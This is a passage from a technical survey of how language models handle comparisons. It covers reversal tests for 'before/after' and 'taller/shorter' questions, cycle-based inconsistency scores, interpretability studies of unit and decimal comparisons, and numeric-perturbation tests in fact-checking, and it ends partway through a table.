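1. The model rewrites the question with a small change that alters its meaning in time, such as "before" to "after".
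2. It answers the rewritten question.
3. It answers the original question, with the rewritten question and its answer still in view.

Suppose a story implies that a couple moved to Maine and then got married, and the question is whether they married before they moved. The model first answers the opposite question, whether they married after they moved. If that answer is Yes, the answer to the original question must be No.

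A No to the rewritten question would not settle the original one, because the two events might have overlapped. Kim and Hwang also let the model reconsider both answers in the last step, because its answer to the rewritten question may be wrong. With Llama 3 8B, this worked better than reversing that answer.

The method was tested on three datasets. TempEvalQA-Bi, introduced in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, has 224 pairs of yes-or-no questions about news articles, made by swapping "before" and "after". TRACIE covers the timing of events that a short story only implies, such as when a boy started looking for a cap that he found after a roller coaster ride. In MC-TACO, the rewritten version might change "1 year" to "centuries".

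In the table, the first figure in each cell is for answering directly and the second is for the new method:

| Model | TempEvalQA-Bi accuracy | TempEvalQA-Bi inconsistency | TRACIE accuracy | TRACIE inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4% → 75.9% | 57.6% → 32.7% | 57.4% → 68.8% | 75.2% → 39.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% → 87.3% | 39.7% → 19.2% | 79.9% → 86.5% | 29.6% → 12.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.8% → 88.8% | 36.6% → 19.6% | 74.6% → 82.5% | 38.2% → 20.2% |
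| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 93.8% | 20.1% → 8.0% | 80.1% → 85.8% | 27.0% → 17.6% |

Kim and Hwang count a group of related questions as inconsistent if the model gets any of them wrong, so their inconsistency measure is 100% minus contrast consistency. A group can therefore count as inconsistent even if the model's answers don't contradict each other.

On MC-TACO, accuracy rose by 10.7 points for GPT-4o and 11.8 for GPT-4o-mini, but by only 1 point for Llama 3 8B. That small gain disappeared when Kim and Hwang gave the new method and ordinary step-by-step reasoning a similar number of worked examples. Accuracy was then 78.7% with the new method and 78.9% with ordinary reasoning, although the new method was still slightly less inconsistent.

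Direct answering is also a weak baseline, because it uses one prompt and the new method uses three. When GPT-4o reviewed and revised its own answers, it reached 93.1% on TempEvalQA-Bi, only 0.7 points below the new method, or about three questions out of 448. On TRACIE, the difference was 3.1 points.

The method can also make results worse. On TimexNLI, which tests the order of explicit times, Llama 3 8B scored 67.3% with the method, 68.0% when answering directly and 74.0% with step-by-step reasoning. For GPT-4o-mini, the method worked about as well as step-by-step reasoning on TimexNLI but slightly worse on TimeQA, which also contains explicit dates. Kim and Hwang suggest that questions with explicit times or dates depend more on arithmetic.

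Llama 3 8B was most consistent with one rewritten question and less consistent with three, five or seven. Combining the steps into a single prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TempEvalQA-Bi from 88.8% to 80.8%, slightly below its score with step-by-step reasoning. But the combined prompt raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MC-TACO from 78.7% to 83.1%.

Another approach is to change how the model processes the question. *Temporal Token Matters* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the attention heads that affect answers about event order. Attention heads are components that control which parts of the text a model draws on at each point. A few heads affected the answers, and some of these focused on words such as "before" and "after". Adjusting these heads' attention improved the models' answers, which is evidence that some of the errors come from how models use the comparison word.

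## Whether many comparisons fit a single ordering

A model can pass every reversal test on a set of items and still give answers that fit no single ordering. Suppose it answers that Alice is taller than Beth, Beth is taller than Carol, and Carol is taller than Alice. These answers form a cycle, so no three heights fit them. But the model can still pass the reversal test for each pair. For Alice and Beth, it can answer No to "Is Beth taller than Alice?" and Yes to "Is Beth shorter than Alice?"

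The cycle breaks transitivity, the rule that if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. Real heights obey this rule, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong. The model's pair accuracy can therefore be at most two thirds, even if its flip rate is 100%.

Three items form three pairs, and each pair has two possible directions, so there are 2³ = 8 sets of answers. Six of these are orderings and two are cycles. A model that chose each direction at random, but kept to it whenever the comparison was reversed, would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. For n items there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) sets of answers and n! orderings. Five people give 1,024 sets and 120 orderings, so 88% of the sets contain a cycle.

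If a model has compared every pair, a tester only needs to check groups of three to find out whether the answers fit a single ordering. For example, a model might rank A as taller than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. If it also ranks C as taller than A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it ranks A as taller than C, then A, C and D form one.

### Counting the answers that don't fit

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, measure how far a model's answers are from a single ordering. They treat each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one, so "A is before B" and "B is after A" both give an arrow from A to B. They ask about every pair in both orders, which gives N(N−1) arrows for N items. If the answers are consistent, it is possible to line up the items so that every arrow points forwards. If not, let r be the smallest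 number of backward arrows in any line-up. The inconsistency score is

r / (N(N−1)/2).

r can never be larger than half the number of arrows, because if more than half point backwards, reversing the line-up leaves fewer than half pointing backwards. The denominator is therefore half the number of arrows, which makes the score twice the share of answers that would have to change.

Here are five imaginary models answering six questions about three writers, A, B and C, who were born in that order:

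| Model | Arrows | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer right | A→B, B→C and A→C, twice each | 0 | 0% |
| Every answer wrong | B→A, C→B and C→A, twice each | 0 | 0% |
| Contradicts itself about A and C | A→B and B→C twice each, A→C and C→A once each | 1 | 33% |
| Cycle that passes every reversal | A→B, B→C and C→A, twice each | 2 | 67% |
| Always answers "before" | One arrow in each direction for every pair | 3 | 100% |

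As with the flip rate, a model can get a perfect score with every answer wrong, because a fully reversed ordering is still consistent.

The score also combines two faults, answer bias and cycles. Swapping the two events in a single question would reveal a model that always answers "before", whereas finding a cycle requires three events. Counting contradictory pairs separately from cycles would distinguish the two faults. Lin and colleagues report only the combined score, but they list a preference for "before" or "after" among the main causes of inconsistency. The other main causes are giving different dates for the same event and reasoning errors, such as comparing B with A and then not converting the result to answer a question about A and B.

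The smallest r is hard to compute for large sets, so Lin and colleagues approximate it. They sort the items by how many arrows point to each one and count the backward arrows in that order. Another order may have fewer backward arrows, so the reported scores are upper limits.

### Dates and places

Lin and colleagues tested twelve models on three lists of 20 items. One contains books, films and other works from 2000 to 2009, and the other two contain "ancient" figures, such as the medieval poet Hugh Primas, and recent ones, such as Steve Jobs. The models analysed the dates in writing before choosing "before" or "after". These are the inconsistency scores of six of them:

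| Model | Works | "Ancient" figures | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.68% | 9.50% | 1.05% |
| GPT-4o | 4.21% | 13.68% | 1.07% |
| o4-mini | 14.74% | 14.74% | 3.68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.94% | 25.93% | 27.03% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.16% | 57.14% | 62.96% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.38% | 83.73% | 64.36% |

Twenty items make 190 pairs and 380 questions, so GPT-4o's 4.21% on the works means that 8 of its 380 answers did not fit a single ordering. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were least consistent on the "ancient" figures. Historians are often unsure when medieval people were born, and a model may recall a different year each time. The contradictions could therefore come from missing facts rather than difficulty with "before" or "after".

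A model that answered at random would contradict itself on about half the pairs, which alone would give it a score of about 50%. Cycles among the other pairs would raise the score further. DeepSeek-V2-16B's answers about the "ancient" figures may therefore be little better than guesses. Llama 3 8B was more consistent than the much larger Qwen3-235B on two of the three lists, so size did not reliably predict consistency.

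For US cities and states, the models had to choose between northeast, northwest, southeast and southwest. Lin and colleagues scored the east-west and north-south parts of each answer separately. GPT-4o was perfectly consistent on both parts for cities. Llama 3 8B scored 82.2% on east-west comparisons of cities but only 25.5% on north-south ones, and Qwen2-7B scored 83.9% and 17.9%.

The paper attributes this difference to negative longitudes. Places in the United States have negative longitudes when degrees east count as positive, so a city at −82° is east of one at −91°, although 91 is larger than 82. But a model that always ignored the minus sign would reverse the order of the cities and score 0%. The high scores suggest that the models handled the sign inconsistently across questions, or that they favoured certain answers.

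### Repairing contradictory answers

Lin and colleagues propose two ways to turn a model's answers into a single ordering. The graph method finds groups of items that are connected by cycles, lines up the items, and flips the backward arrows. The energy method gives each item a position x on a line. For every answer that i comes before j, it adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ).

The penalty is zero if j is at least one unit after i. If i is at 5 and j is at 2, the penalty is 4. The method moves the items to reduce the total penalty. The resulting order cannot contain a cycle, because each item has only one position.

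The energy method sometimes finds a better ordering than the graph method, but it can also do much worse. For o1-mini's answers about the works, it reduced the inconsistency score from 21.93% to 18.95%. For DeepSeek-V2-16B's answers about recent figures, it gave a score of 112.11%, which means that its ordering contradicted more than half of the answers and that the reverse ordering would have fitted them better.

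Both methods follow the majority of a model's answers, so they recover the truth only if most of those answers are right. When Lin and colleagues took the true positions of the US states and flipped a small share of the arrows at random, the energy method recovered almost the correct order. The graph method made real answers from GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B consistent, but GPT-4o's repaired map resembled the United States while Qwen2-7B's looked nearly random.

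Another procedure corrects some answers using true relations and infers others by transitivity. For GPT-4o's east-west ordering of the states, it needed only 14 true relations. Of the 1,275 relations in the final ordering, 1,258 came from the model's original answers.

Training models on the underlying facts was less successful. After Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the correct dates and locations, it dated 80% of the works correctly, up from 15%, but its inconsistency score on them fell by only 1.2 points. Qwen2-7B's inconsistency score rose by 23 points. This agrees with Lehmann and colleagues' finding that models have often learned numbers that they don't use in comparisons.

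### Chains that mix "taller" and "shorter"

Models can be inconsistent even when the prompt supplies the facts. Lin and colleagues described 20 invented places to GPT-4o. Its east-west inconsistency was 0% when the prompt gave each place's coordinates, but 72.7% when it gave each position only relative to the previous place. In another test, the relations in the prompt contradicted each other, and models could answer that the relations were inconsistent. GPT-4o did so in 15% of cases and o4-mini in 98.95%.

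In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) used much shorter chains to study how models store such relations. A typical prompt states that Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, then asks whether Carol is shorter than Alice. Either statement can use "shorter" instead, and other prompts use "faster" and "slower". The models can answer Yes, No or Unknown.

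| Alice compared with Beth | Beth compared with Carol | Alice compared with Carol |
|---|---|---|
| taller | taller | taller |
| shorter | shorter | shorter |
| taller | shorter | unknown |
| shorter | taller | unknown |

If the comparison words in these chains are mixed, the question has no answer, because Beth is then either the shortest or the tallest of the three and the other two can't be ranked. Among 11 open models with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones reliably answered questions about most kinds of unstated relation, even when invented strings replaced the names. But Qin and colleagues report that the models do not reliably answer "Unknown" when the statements leave the order open.

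These errors do not show whether mixing comparison words makes a valid inference harder to draw. A better test would be "Alice is taller than Beth. Carol is shorter than Beth." This means the same as "Alice is taller than Beth. Beth is taller than Carol," but the model has to convert one statement into its converse. The line-ups in which Jiang and Zhai mixed "in front of" with "behind" come closer to this test.

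Qin and colleagues also asked whether models build an internal map. A model might give each person a position on a height scale as it reads, or it might store each comparison as a separate link and combine the links when it gets a question. To find out, the researchers recorded a model's internal activations on two prompts:

- Alice is taller than Beth. Beth is taller than Carol.
- Alice is shorter than Beth. Beth is taller than Carol.

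Qin and colleagues then replaced the activations for "taller than Carol" in the first prompt with those from the second. Answers about Alice and Carol should follow the second prompt if these activations contained Carol's position relative to everyone, and the first prompt if they contained only Carol's link to Beth. The answers generally followed the first prompt, across models and many kinds of relation. The researchers conclude that models mainly store pairwise links and combine them when a question requires it, without placing everyone in one coordinate system.

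Most exceptions were in family trees, where some answers followed the second prompt. The results for height and speed are also harder to interpret because the right answer to the second prompt is "Unknown", which the models do not reliably give.

Separate links would help explain contradictions, because a set of links need not fit a single ordering. The researchers created a contradiction by editing what Gemma 3 27B had stored about a family. Its answers still gave Beth as Alice's daughter but now gave Daisy as Beth's mother. When the questions were yes-or-no, a similar edit changed the answers in both directions.

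### Near and distant comparisons

Varying the distance between items in the ordering is another way to study how a model compares them. If the model reads their positions from an internal line, distant items should be easier to tell apart than close ones. If it works through a chain of links, distant items should be harder to compare, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

Suppose that each item's position on the line has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one rank. The chance of putting two items d ranks apart in the right order is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This chance rises with d. For a chain in which each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of completing all d steps is 0.95^d, which falls with d.

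| Ranks apart | Positions on a line | Chain of links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 74% |

Psychologists call the improvement with distance the symbolic distance effect and have found it in people and many other animals. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found supporting evidence in small models, which had a line-like internal ordering. Their confidence rose with distance even when accuracy was already at its maximum. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters had a similar internal structure.

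In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for both patterns in people and in 22 open language models. One test used familiar items, such as countries ordered by population, with no comparisons in the prompt. The other used common first names with made-up heights. Its prompt listed ten shuffled comparisons between neighbours in the ordering, which the model had to combine. Both tests included every pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "True" would score 50%.

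Four models did no better than chance on the familiar items. When answering without written reasoning, 15 of the other 18 became more accurate with distance on the familiar items and less accurate with distance on the new ones. Forty people showed the same contrast after learning the order of seven pictures. Their response times rose with distance only on the new items, as expected if they were working through the links one by one.

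The same model can therefore do well on distant comparisons in one test and badly on them in the other. A model will look better on a reversal test that uses only very different familiar items than on one that uses close items. With a long chain of new items, a model may fail because it cannot combine the links, even if it handles "taller" and "shorter" correctly.

In the familiar test, items further apart in rank also differed more in value. Countries six ranks apart, for example, differed in population by a factor of about 18. The rise in accuracy could therefore come from the size of the difference rather than the number of ranks. Russin and colleagues also chose the spacing using a pilot on Qwen3-32B, so that accuracy would be close to chance for neighbours and close to perfect for the most distant pairs. The result on new items does not hold in every study, since earlier ones found the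 usual distance effect in language models even when the prompt stated the relations.

Changing the model's internal activations gave more direct evidence of two processes. In Qwen3-32B, removing information about an item's rank lowered accuracy on familiar items but did not harm answers reached through written reasoning. Disabling 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads had the opposite effect. This fits Qin and colleagues' conclusion about pairwise links, because they also studied relations that the prompt had just introduced.

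Russin and colleagues also reversed the real ordering of familiar items, for example by describing the smaller of two countries as larger, and told models to use only the comparisons in the prompt. A reversed ordering is still consistent, so a model that followed the comparisons could answer every question. But in 81 of 110 combinations of model and quantity, accuracy was higher when the comparisons matched reality. Written reasoning helped models overcome this. In 98 of the 110 combinations, accuracy on the reversed orderings rose as models had more room to reason.

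## Quantities written with numbers and units

The question "Which is larger, 90 cm or 2 m?" states both lengths, so a model only needs to know that a metre is 100 centimetres and doesn't have to recall facts about rivers or countries. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* to study how models combine a number with a unit.

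The tests used five pretrained models (Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion) and two Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions. The questions covered metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric masses, and mixtures of metric and imperial units, with numbers from 0.001 to 10,000. The models answered without first writing out any reasoning.

The wording varied in three ways. Questions used "larger" or "smaller" for length and "heavier" or "lighter" for mass. The quantities came after the question phrase, as in "Which is larger, 90 cm or 2 m?", or before it, as in "Between 90 cm and 2 m, which is larger?" Units were abbreviated ("cm") or spelled out ("centimeter").

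### Accuracy near the point of equality

Sasaki and colleagues measured how far apart two quantities are by the logarithm of their ratio. If the numbers are r₁ and r₂ and the sizes of their units are s₁ and s₂, this margin is

M = log₁₀(r₁/r₂) + log₁₀(s₁/s₂).

M is positive if the quantity on the left is larger. For 90 cm and 2 m, M = log₁₀(90/2) + log₁₀(0.01/1) = 1.65 − 2 = −0.35, so 2 m is larger.

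All seven models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and became less accurate as M approached zero. The paper plots these accuracies as curves but doesn't list the values. Questions that mixed metric and imperial units were generally harder than questions that used one system, and metric lengths were easier than imperial ones.

Qwen3-4B-Base tended to be more accurate when the question asked for the larger quantity than when it asked for the smaller, but not in every set of units. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar gap for named entities, where the popularity of the names could have contributed. Popularity can't explain a gap in accuracy when the model compares quantities such as 90 cm and 2 m, but an inconsistent difference in one small model is weak evidence that low-end words such as "smaller" are harder. Sasaki and colleagues also don't report pair accuracy for the "larger"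 and "smaller" questions.

Putting the quantities after the question phrase and writing unit names in full each usually helped. In every version, accuracy fell when the quantities were nearly equal.

### Separate cues for the number and the unit

A person might compare 90 cm with 2 m by converting both to centimetres. Sasaki and colleagues argue that models instead combine two cues, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. These examples show the cues agreeing and conflicting:

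| Question | Number difference | Unit difference | M | Larger quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m or 2 cm? | +1.65 | +2 | +3.65 | 90 m |
| 90 cm or 2 m? | +1.65 | −2 | −0.35 | 2 m |
| 300 cm or 2 m? | +2.18 | −2 | +0.18 | 300 cm |

The number and the unit are both cues that 90 m is longer than 2 cm, because 90 is more than 2 and a metre is longer than a centimetre. The cues conflict for 90 cm and 2 m, because 90 cm has the larger number but 2 m has the larger unit.

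Separate cues can give the right answer, since the two exact differences add up to M. Coarse cues lead to errors. For example, a model that used only the direction of each difference could not distinguish "90 cm or 2 m?" from "300 cm or 2 m?", because the left quantity has the larger number and the smaller unit in both. It would choose the same side each time and get one question wrong.

When Sasaki and colleagues varied the two differences separately for Qwen3-4B-Base, errors were concentrated where the cues nearly cancelled out, which happens exactly when the quantities are almost equal. A model that converted both quantities to one scale with small errors would show the same pattern.

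### Predicting the model's preferences

To compare the explanations, Sasaki and colleagues trained surrogate models, simple models that predict the behaviour of a more complex one. For each question, they measured how much more likely the language model was to give the left answer than the right one. They used linear regression to predict this preference from various cues, training on 20,000 questions and testing on 5,000.

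The scores below are for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Each is an R², the share of the variation in preferences that the surrogate explains. "Close pairs" have an M between −0.2 and 0.2, so the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| Information given to the surrogate | R², all pairs | R², close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
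| Exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the directions of the two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The two differences in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |

Coarse cues predicted the model's preferences better than exact values did, especially for close pairs. This is the main evidence that the model relies on rough rules.

However, the comparison is somewhat biased against exact conversion, because M is near zero for every close pair and a linear function of M therefore predicts almost no preference. Even a model that converted perfectly and always strongly preferred the larger quantity would not fit that prediction. Sasaki and colleagues did not test a surrogate that used only the direction of M, which would have represented such a model better.

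Pairs with the same unit could also raise the score for the coarse cues. If the close pairs include questions such as "1.1 m or 1.2 m?", comparing the numbers alone gives the right answer, and the model may strongly prefer it. Reporting separate scores for pairs with different units would show how much of the result depends on conflicting cues.

The directions also worked poorly for mixed metric and imperial lengths. They explained 0.703 of the variation across all pairs, less than M (0.777), and were worse for close pairs than always predicting the average preference. One likely reason is that the directions treat the small difference between a yard and a metre like the huge one between a millimetre and a kilometre. Coarse steps, which keep some information about size, scored 0.851 for all pairs and 0.303 for close ones.

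### Replacing parts of the model's activations

A cue can predict a model's answers without causing them. To test for a causal role, Sasaki and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for the part of a model's activations that carries a chosen piece of information. For example:

1. The model reads "Which is larger, 90 cm or 2 m?" and two other questions. "500 km or 2 km?" supplies a number difference of +2.40, and "3 cm or 7 m?" supplies a unit difference of −2.
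2. At one layer and one point in the text, the researchers rewrite the activations in new coordinates. They assign one block of coordinates to the number difference and another to the unit difference.
3. They replace these two blocks in the original question with the corresponding blocks from the other questions. The model then continues from the altered activations.
4. The new differences add up to +0.40, so the model should now choose the quantity on the left, 90 cm, instead of 2 m.

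A training procedure adjusts the coordinates, using 20,000 such examples, to make the answers match the expected ones. The researchers then test the adjusted coordinates on 1,000 new examples, where chance accuracy is 50%.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the replacement worked best at the end of the second unit, where the answers matched in 87.9% of cases at layer 8 and 93.9% at layer 16. Searching for the two quantities on a common scale, or for the separate numbers and units, did better than chance but worked less well. The ranking was similar in the other models and sets of units.

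This is evidence that the activations contain usable information about the number difference and the unit difference, and that changing that information can change the answer. Only the surrogates provide evidence that the cues are coarse, because the expected answer in step 4 comes from adding the exact differences, which is the correct rule.

The search can also find shortcuts, which are parts of the activations that control the answer when altered but play little role in normal use. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, note this risk in their own use of the method. They add that a successful replacement doesn't prove the model needs that part, because the model may have other ways to reach the answer. Sasaki and colleagues also say that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism.

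The surrogate and causal analyses both used only questions asking for the larger quantity. A reversal test could apply the coordinates learned from "larger" questions to "smaller" ones. If the model uses the same differences for both, the same replacement should push its answer in the opposite direction.

The findings may not apply to models that reason before answering. Qwen3-4B-Thinking often converted units explicitly. When comparing 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, for example, it rewrote the first length as 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second as the longer.

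### Numbers without units

Hindupur and colleagues studied a simpler task, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to give the larger of two two-digit numbers. They found that the model combines information about both numbers, compares them within limited ranges, and then merges these partial results into one signal for which number is larger.

This signal identifies the position of the larger number, not its value. When the researchers copied activations from a question about 60 and 10 into one about 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The model could use the same signal to find the minimum by choosing the other position, but the study tested only the maximum.

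Language models made well-known errors comparing decimals in 2024. According to TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024), GPT-4o, Kimi and Doubao gave wrong answers when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. ChatGPT and Kimi corrected themselves when users added "in terms of numerical value". Some of the errors may therefore have come from reading the numbers in another way, such as software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

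Another cause is treating the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned that 9.11 was larger than 9.8 because 11 is greater than 8. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a smaller reasoning model compared 8.11 with 8.9 and avoided this mistake by rewriting 0.9 as 0.90.

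Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the error to tokenization, the splitting of text into pieces before a model processes it. If "11" is a single piece, a model may compare it directly with "9". But Qwen2.5 splits numbers into individual digits and still made the mistake, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The error also depends on the prompt and the particular numbers. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B always chose 9.11 over 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but never in a simpler format. In the question-and-answer format, the model still correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25. A model that consistently read the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers would have got all three wrong.

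Newer models correctly compare 9.11 and 9.9. In *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, an informal poll by the AI company Opper, all four models correctly answered No, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Those three also correctly answered Yes in Opper's *is 9.9 bigger than 9.12?*, so a fixed preference for one answer word doesn't explain their success. In another Opper poll, GPT-5.4 correctly chose 9.9, but Llama 3.1 8B chose 9.11. Each poll records only one answer per model, and the question is so well known that newer models may have learned the answer during training.

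Comparing longer decimals remains difficult for language models. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 and found that Claude could compare much longer decimals than the other two before its accuracy fell below 90%. This evidence is limited because the paper gives few details about the comparison tasks and its reference list still contains a note to verify a citation.

Mixing notations also causes errors. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% correctly, while seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number. All the models answered every question correctly when both numbers used the same notation, although the errors with 9.11 show that this doesn't hold for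 every choice of numbers.

A simple classifier trained on the open models' internal activations identified the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases. The activations therefore contained the information needed for the right answer, but the models often didn't use it.

### Asking for the smaller number

Yuchi and colleagues, Sandoval, and Hindupur and colleagues asked only for the larger number. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes separate tasks for the larger and the smaller number, but Ni groups these as "magnitude comparison".

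Asking which number is smaller would help explain the errors with 9.11 and 9.9. A model that reads .11 as eleven should wrongly choose 9.11 as the larger number and 9.9 as the smaller, so its answer would flip but its pair accuracy would be zero. A model that tends to pick 9.11 whatever the question would choose it both times and get the "smaller" question right.

The closest evidence on the effect of the comparison word comes from arithmetic problems. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) gave models 300 scenarios, each describing two people's time, money or actions. Models had to say whether the second person's total was "more", "less" or "equal". They added one of these words to the prompt, in either a question or a suggestive statement, without changing the quantities.

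Adding the word "more" generally made the models answer "more" incorrectly more often, and adding "less" had the same effect on incorrect answers of "less". The effect was weaker in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet than in smaller models, and written reasoning reduced it. Some of the effect may reflect confusion about which person the answer describes, because one example asks whether Person A spent more although the answer should describe the second person.

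Even without an added word, models often answered "more" when it was wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 26% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B 93%. Comparing only "more" and "less" questions would therefore mix the effect of the wording with the models' existing bias toward answering "more".

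## Changed numbers and limits in fact-checking

In automated fact-checking, a model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the claim is true. If the claim contains a number, a tester can change the number and see whether the verdict changes. A label-flipping edit turns a true claim false or a false one true.

### Six edits to a number

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) edited claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real claims about numbers from fact-checking sources. They used 260 true claims and 604 false ones, each with its evidence, and removed the summaries so that models had to judge from the evidence alone. They changed the numbers in six ways and checked the edited claims by hand.

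The table shows how often three models recognised that an edit had made a true claim false. The models saw no worked examples and had to answer True or False.

| Edit | Example | Claims | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approximation | 1,000 → about 1,400 | 170 | 94% | 95% | 88% |
| Wrong range | 25% → between 30% and 40% | 188 | 92% | 93% | 82% |
| Random replacement | 100,000 → 423,823 | 213 | 89% | 97% | 91% |
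| Wrong number in words | 300,000 → three hundred and thirty thousand | 213 | 86% | 84% | 69% |
| Negated percentage | 4% → −4% | 51 | 33% | 55% | 63% |
| Masked number | 90,000 → ###### | 213 | 20% | 26% | 11% |

All three models did well on the first three edits. Wrong numbers written as words were harder, especially for Llama. The program raised these numbers by only 10%, whereas it multiplied the approximated numbers by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5. Llama's lower score could therefore come from the smaller change or from the switch to words.

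A model can also score well on false claims if it tends to answer False. GPT-5 accepted only 76% of the original true claims. Aarnes and Setty also made correct versions of some edits, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25%. Gemini rejected 93% of the wrong ranges but accepted only 44% of the correct ones, so it judged both versions correctly for somewhere between 37% and 44% of the claims. GPT-5 accepted 73% of the correct ranges and judged both versions correctly for between 65% and 73% of the claims.

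### Does masking a number make a claim false?

The claim "Wembley Stadium has a seating capacity of ######" doesn't give a capacity that could be wrong. It fits evidence that the stadium seats 90,000, because it has one symbol for each character in "90,000". A reader might assume someone had hidden the number and judge the rest of the sentence, or reply that nobody can check the claim. In *NumPert*, the models had to answer True or False, and only False counted as correct.

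Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking on, judged a claim that state offices had spent "more than $#########" on vehicles. It found $11 million in the evidence, treated the symbols as a placeholder for that figure, and answered True. Masking a number therefore tests how a model treats missing information, not whether it can compare sizes, because the edited claim has no size to compare.

The prompt can also change the result. When Aarnes and Setty added one false example of each edit to the prompt, Qwen3-32B's score on masked numbers rose from 16% to 68%. Its accuracy on the original true claims fell by only 5 points, so most of the improvement probably came from the model learning how the test treats masked numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by only 3 points.

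Negated percentages test magnitude, since growth of −4% is a fall of 4%. The edit resembles changing "rose" to "fell". But the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that they often took the minus sign for a typo, which can be sensible if a negative percentage makes no sense in the claim. The sample is also small. GPT-5's 33% is 17 of 51 claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 47%.

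### Training on edited claims

In a follow-up, Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested newer models and tried to fix the errors by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on QuanTemp claims, using the same six edits. The middle column below gives the average over all label-flipping edits:

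| Model | Original true claims | True claims made false | True claims edited but still true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1% | 74.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 86.4% | 62.8% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on original claims only | 95.8% | 8.7% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on original claims and all edits | 93.2% | 97.7% | 91.4% |

Fine-tuning on the original claims alone made the model much worse at detecting changed numbers. It still labelled 96.8% of the original false claims as false, so it wasn't answering True to everything. It may have learned to judge a claim by its general wording or by how it is discussed in the evidence. Changing one number barely alters either, so the verdict would stay the same.

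GPT-5.4 Pro's 74.0% averages very different results, as GPT-5's average would have. It caught 93% of wrong ranges and 90% of random replacements, but only 39% of negated percentages and 17% of masked numbers. Without the masked numbers, it would average about 87% and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on all edits about 97%, which would shrink the smaller model's lead from 24 points to about 10. Fine-tuning also trained the smaller model to label masked claims as false, a rule GPT-5.4 Pro had no access to. When Aarnes and Setty left masked numbers out of the training, the smaller model caught only 13% of them.

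Training on one kind of edit often taught the model a crude rule. A model trained with random replacements as the only edit caught 94% of wrong ranges but accepted just 18% of correct ones. It had apparently learned to reject ranges in general. Including correct ranges in training fixed this, and the model trained on all edits accepted 93% of correct ranges.

The training also helped with Spanish claims. After fine-tuning on English data, the 8-billion-parameter model caught 97.1% of the label-flipping edits in a Spanish collection, up from 73.7%. The 73.7% figure is uncertain because the original model gave a usable answer to only 175 of 717 edited claims. The result shows that the training carries over to another language, but it doesn't test new kinds of edit because the same program made the English and Spanish edits.

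### Were the gains really largest for near misses?

A fine-tuned model might recognise signs of editing, such as an unusual range, without comparing any numbers. To check for this, Aarnes and Setty grouped the edited claims by how far the new number was from the old one. The table compares the original Qwen3-8B with the version trained on all edits. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the original model's errors that training removed.

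| Change in the number | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 96.1% | 5.9 | 60% |
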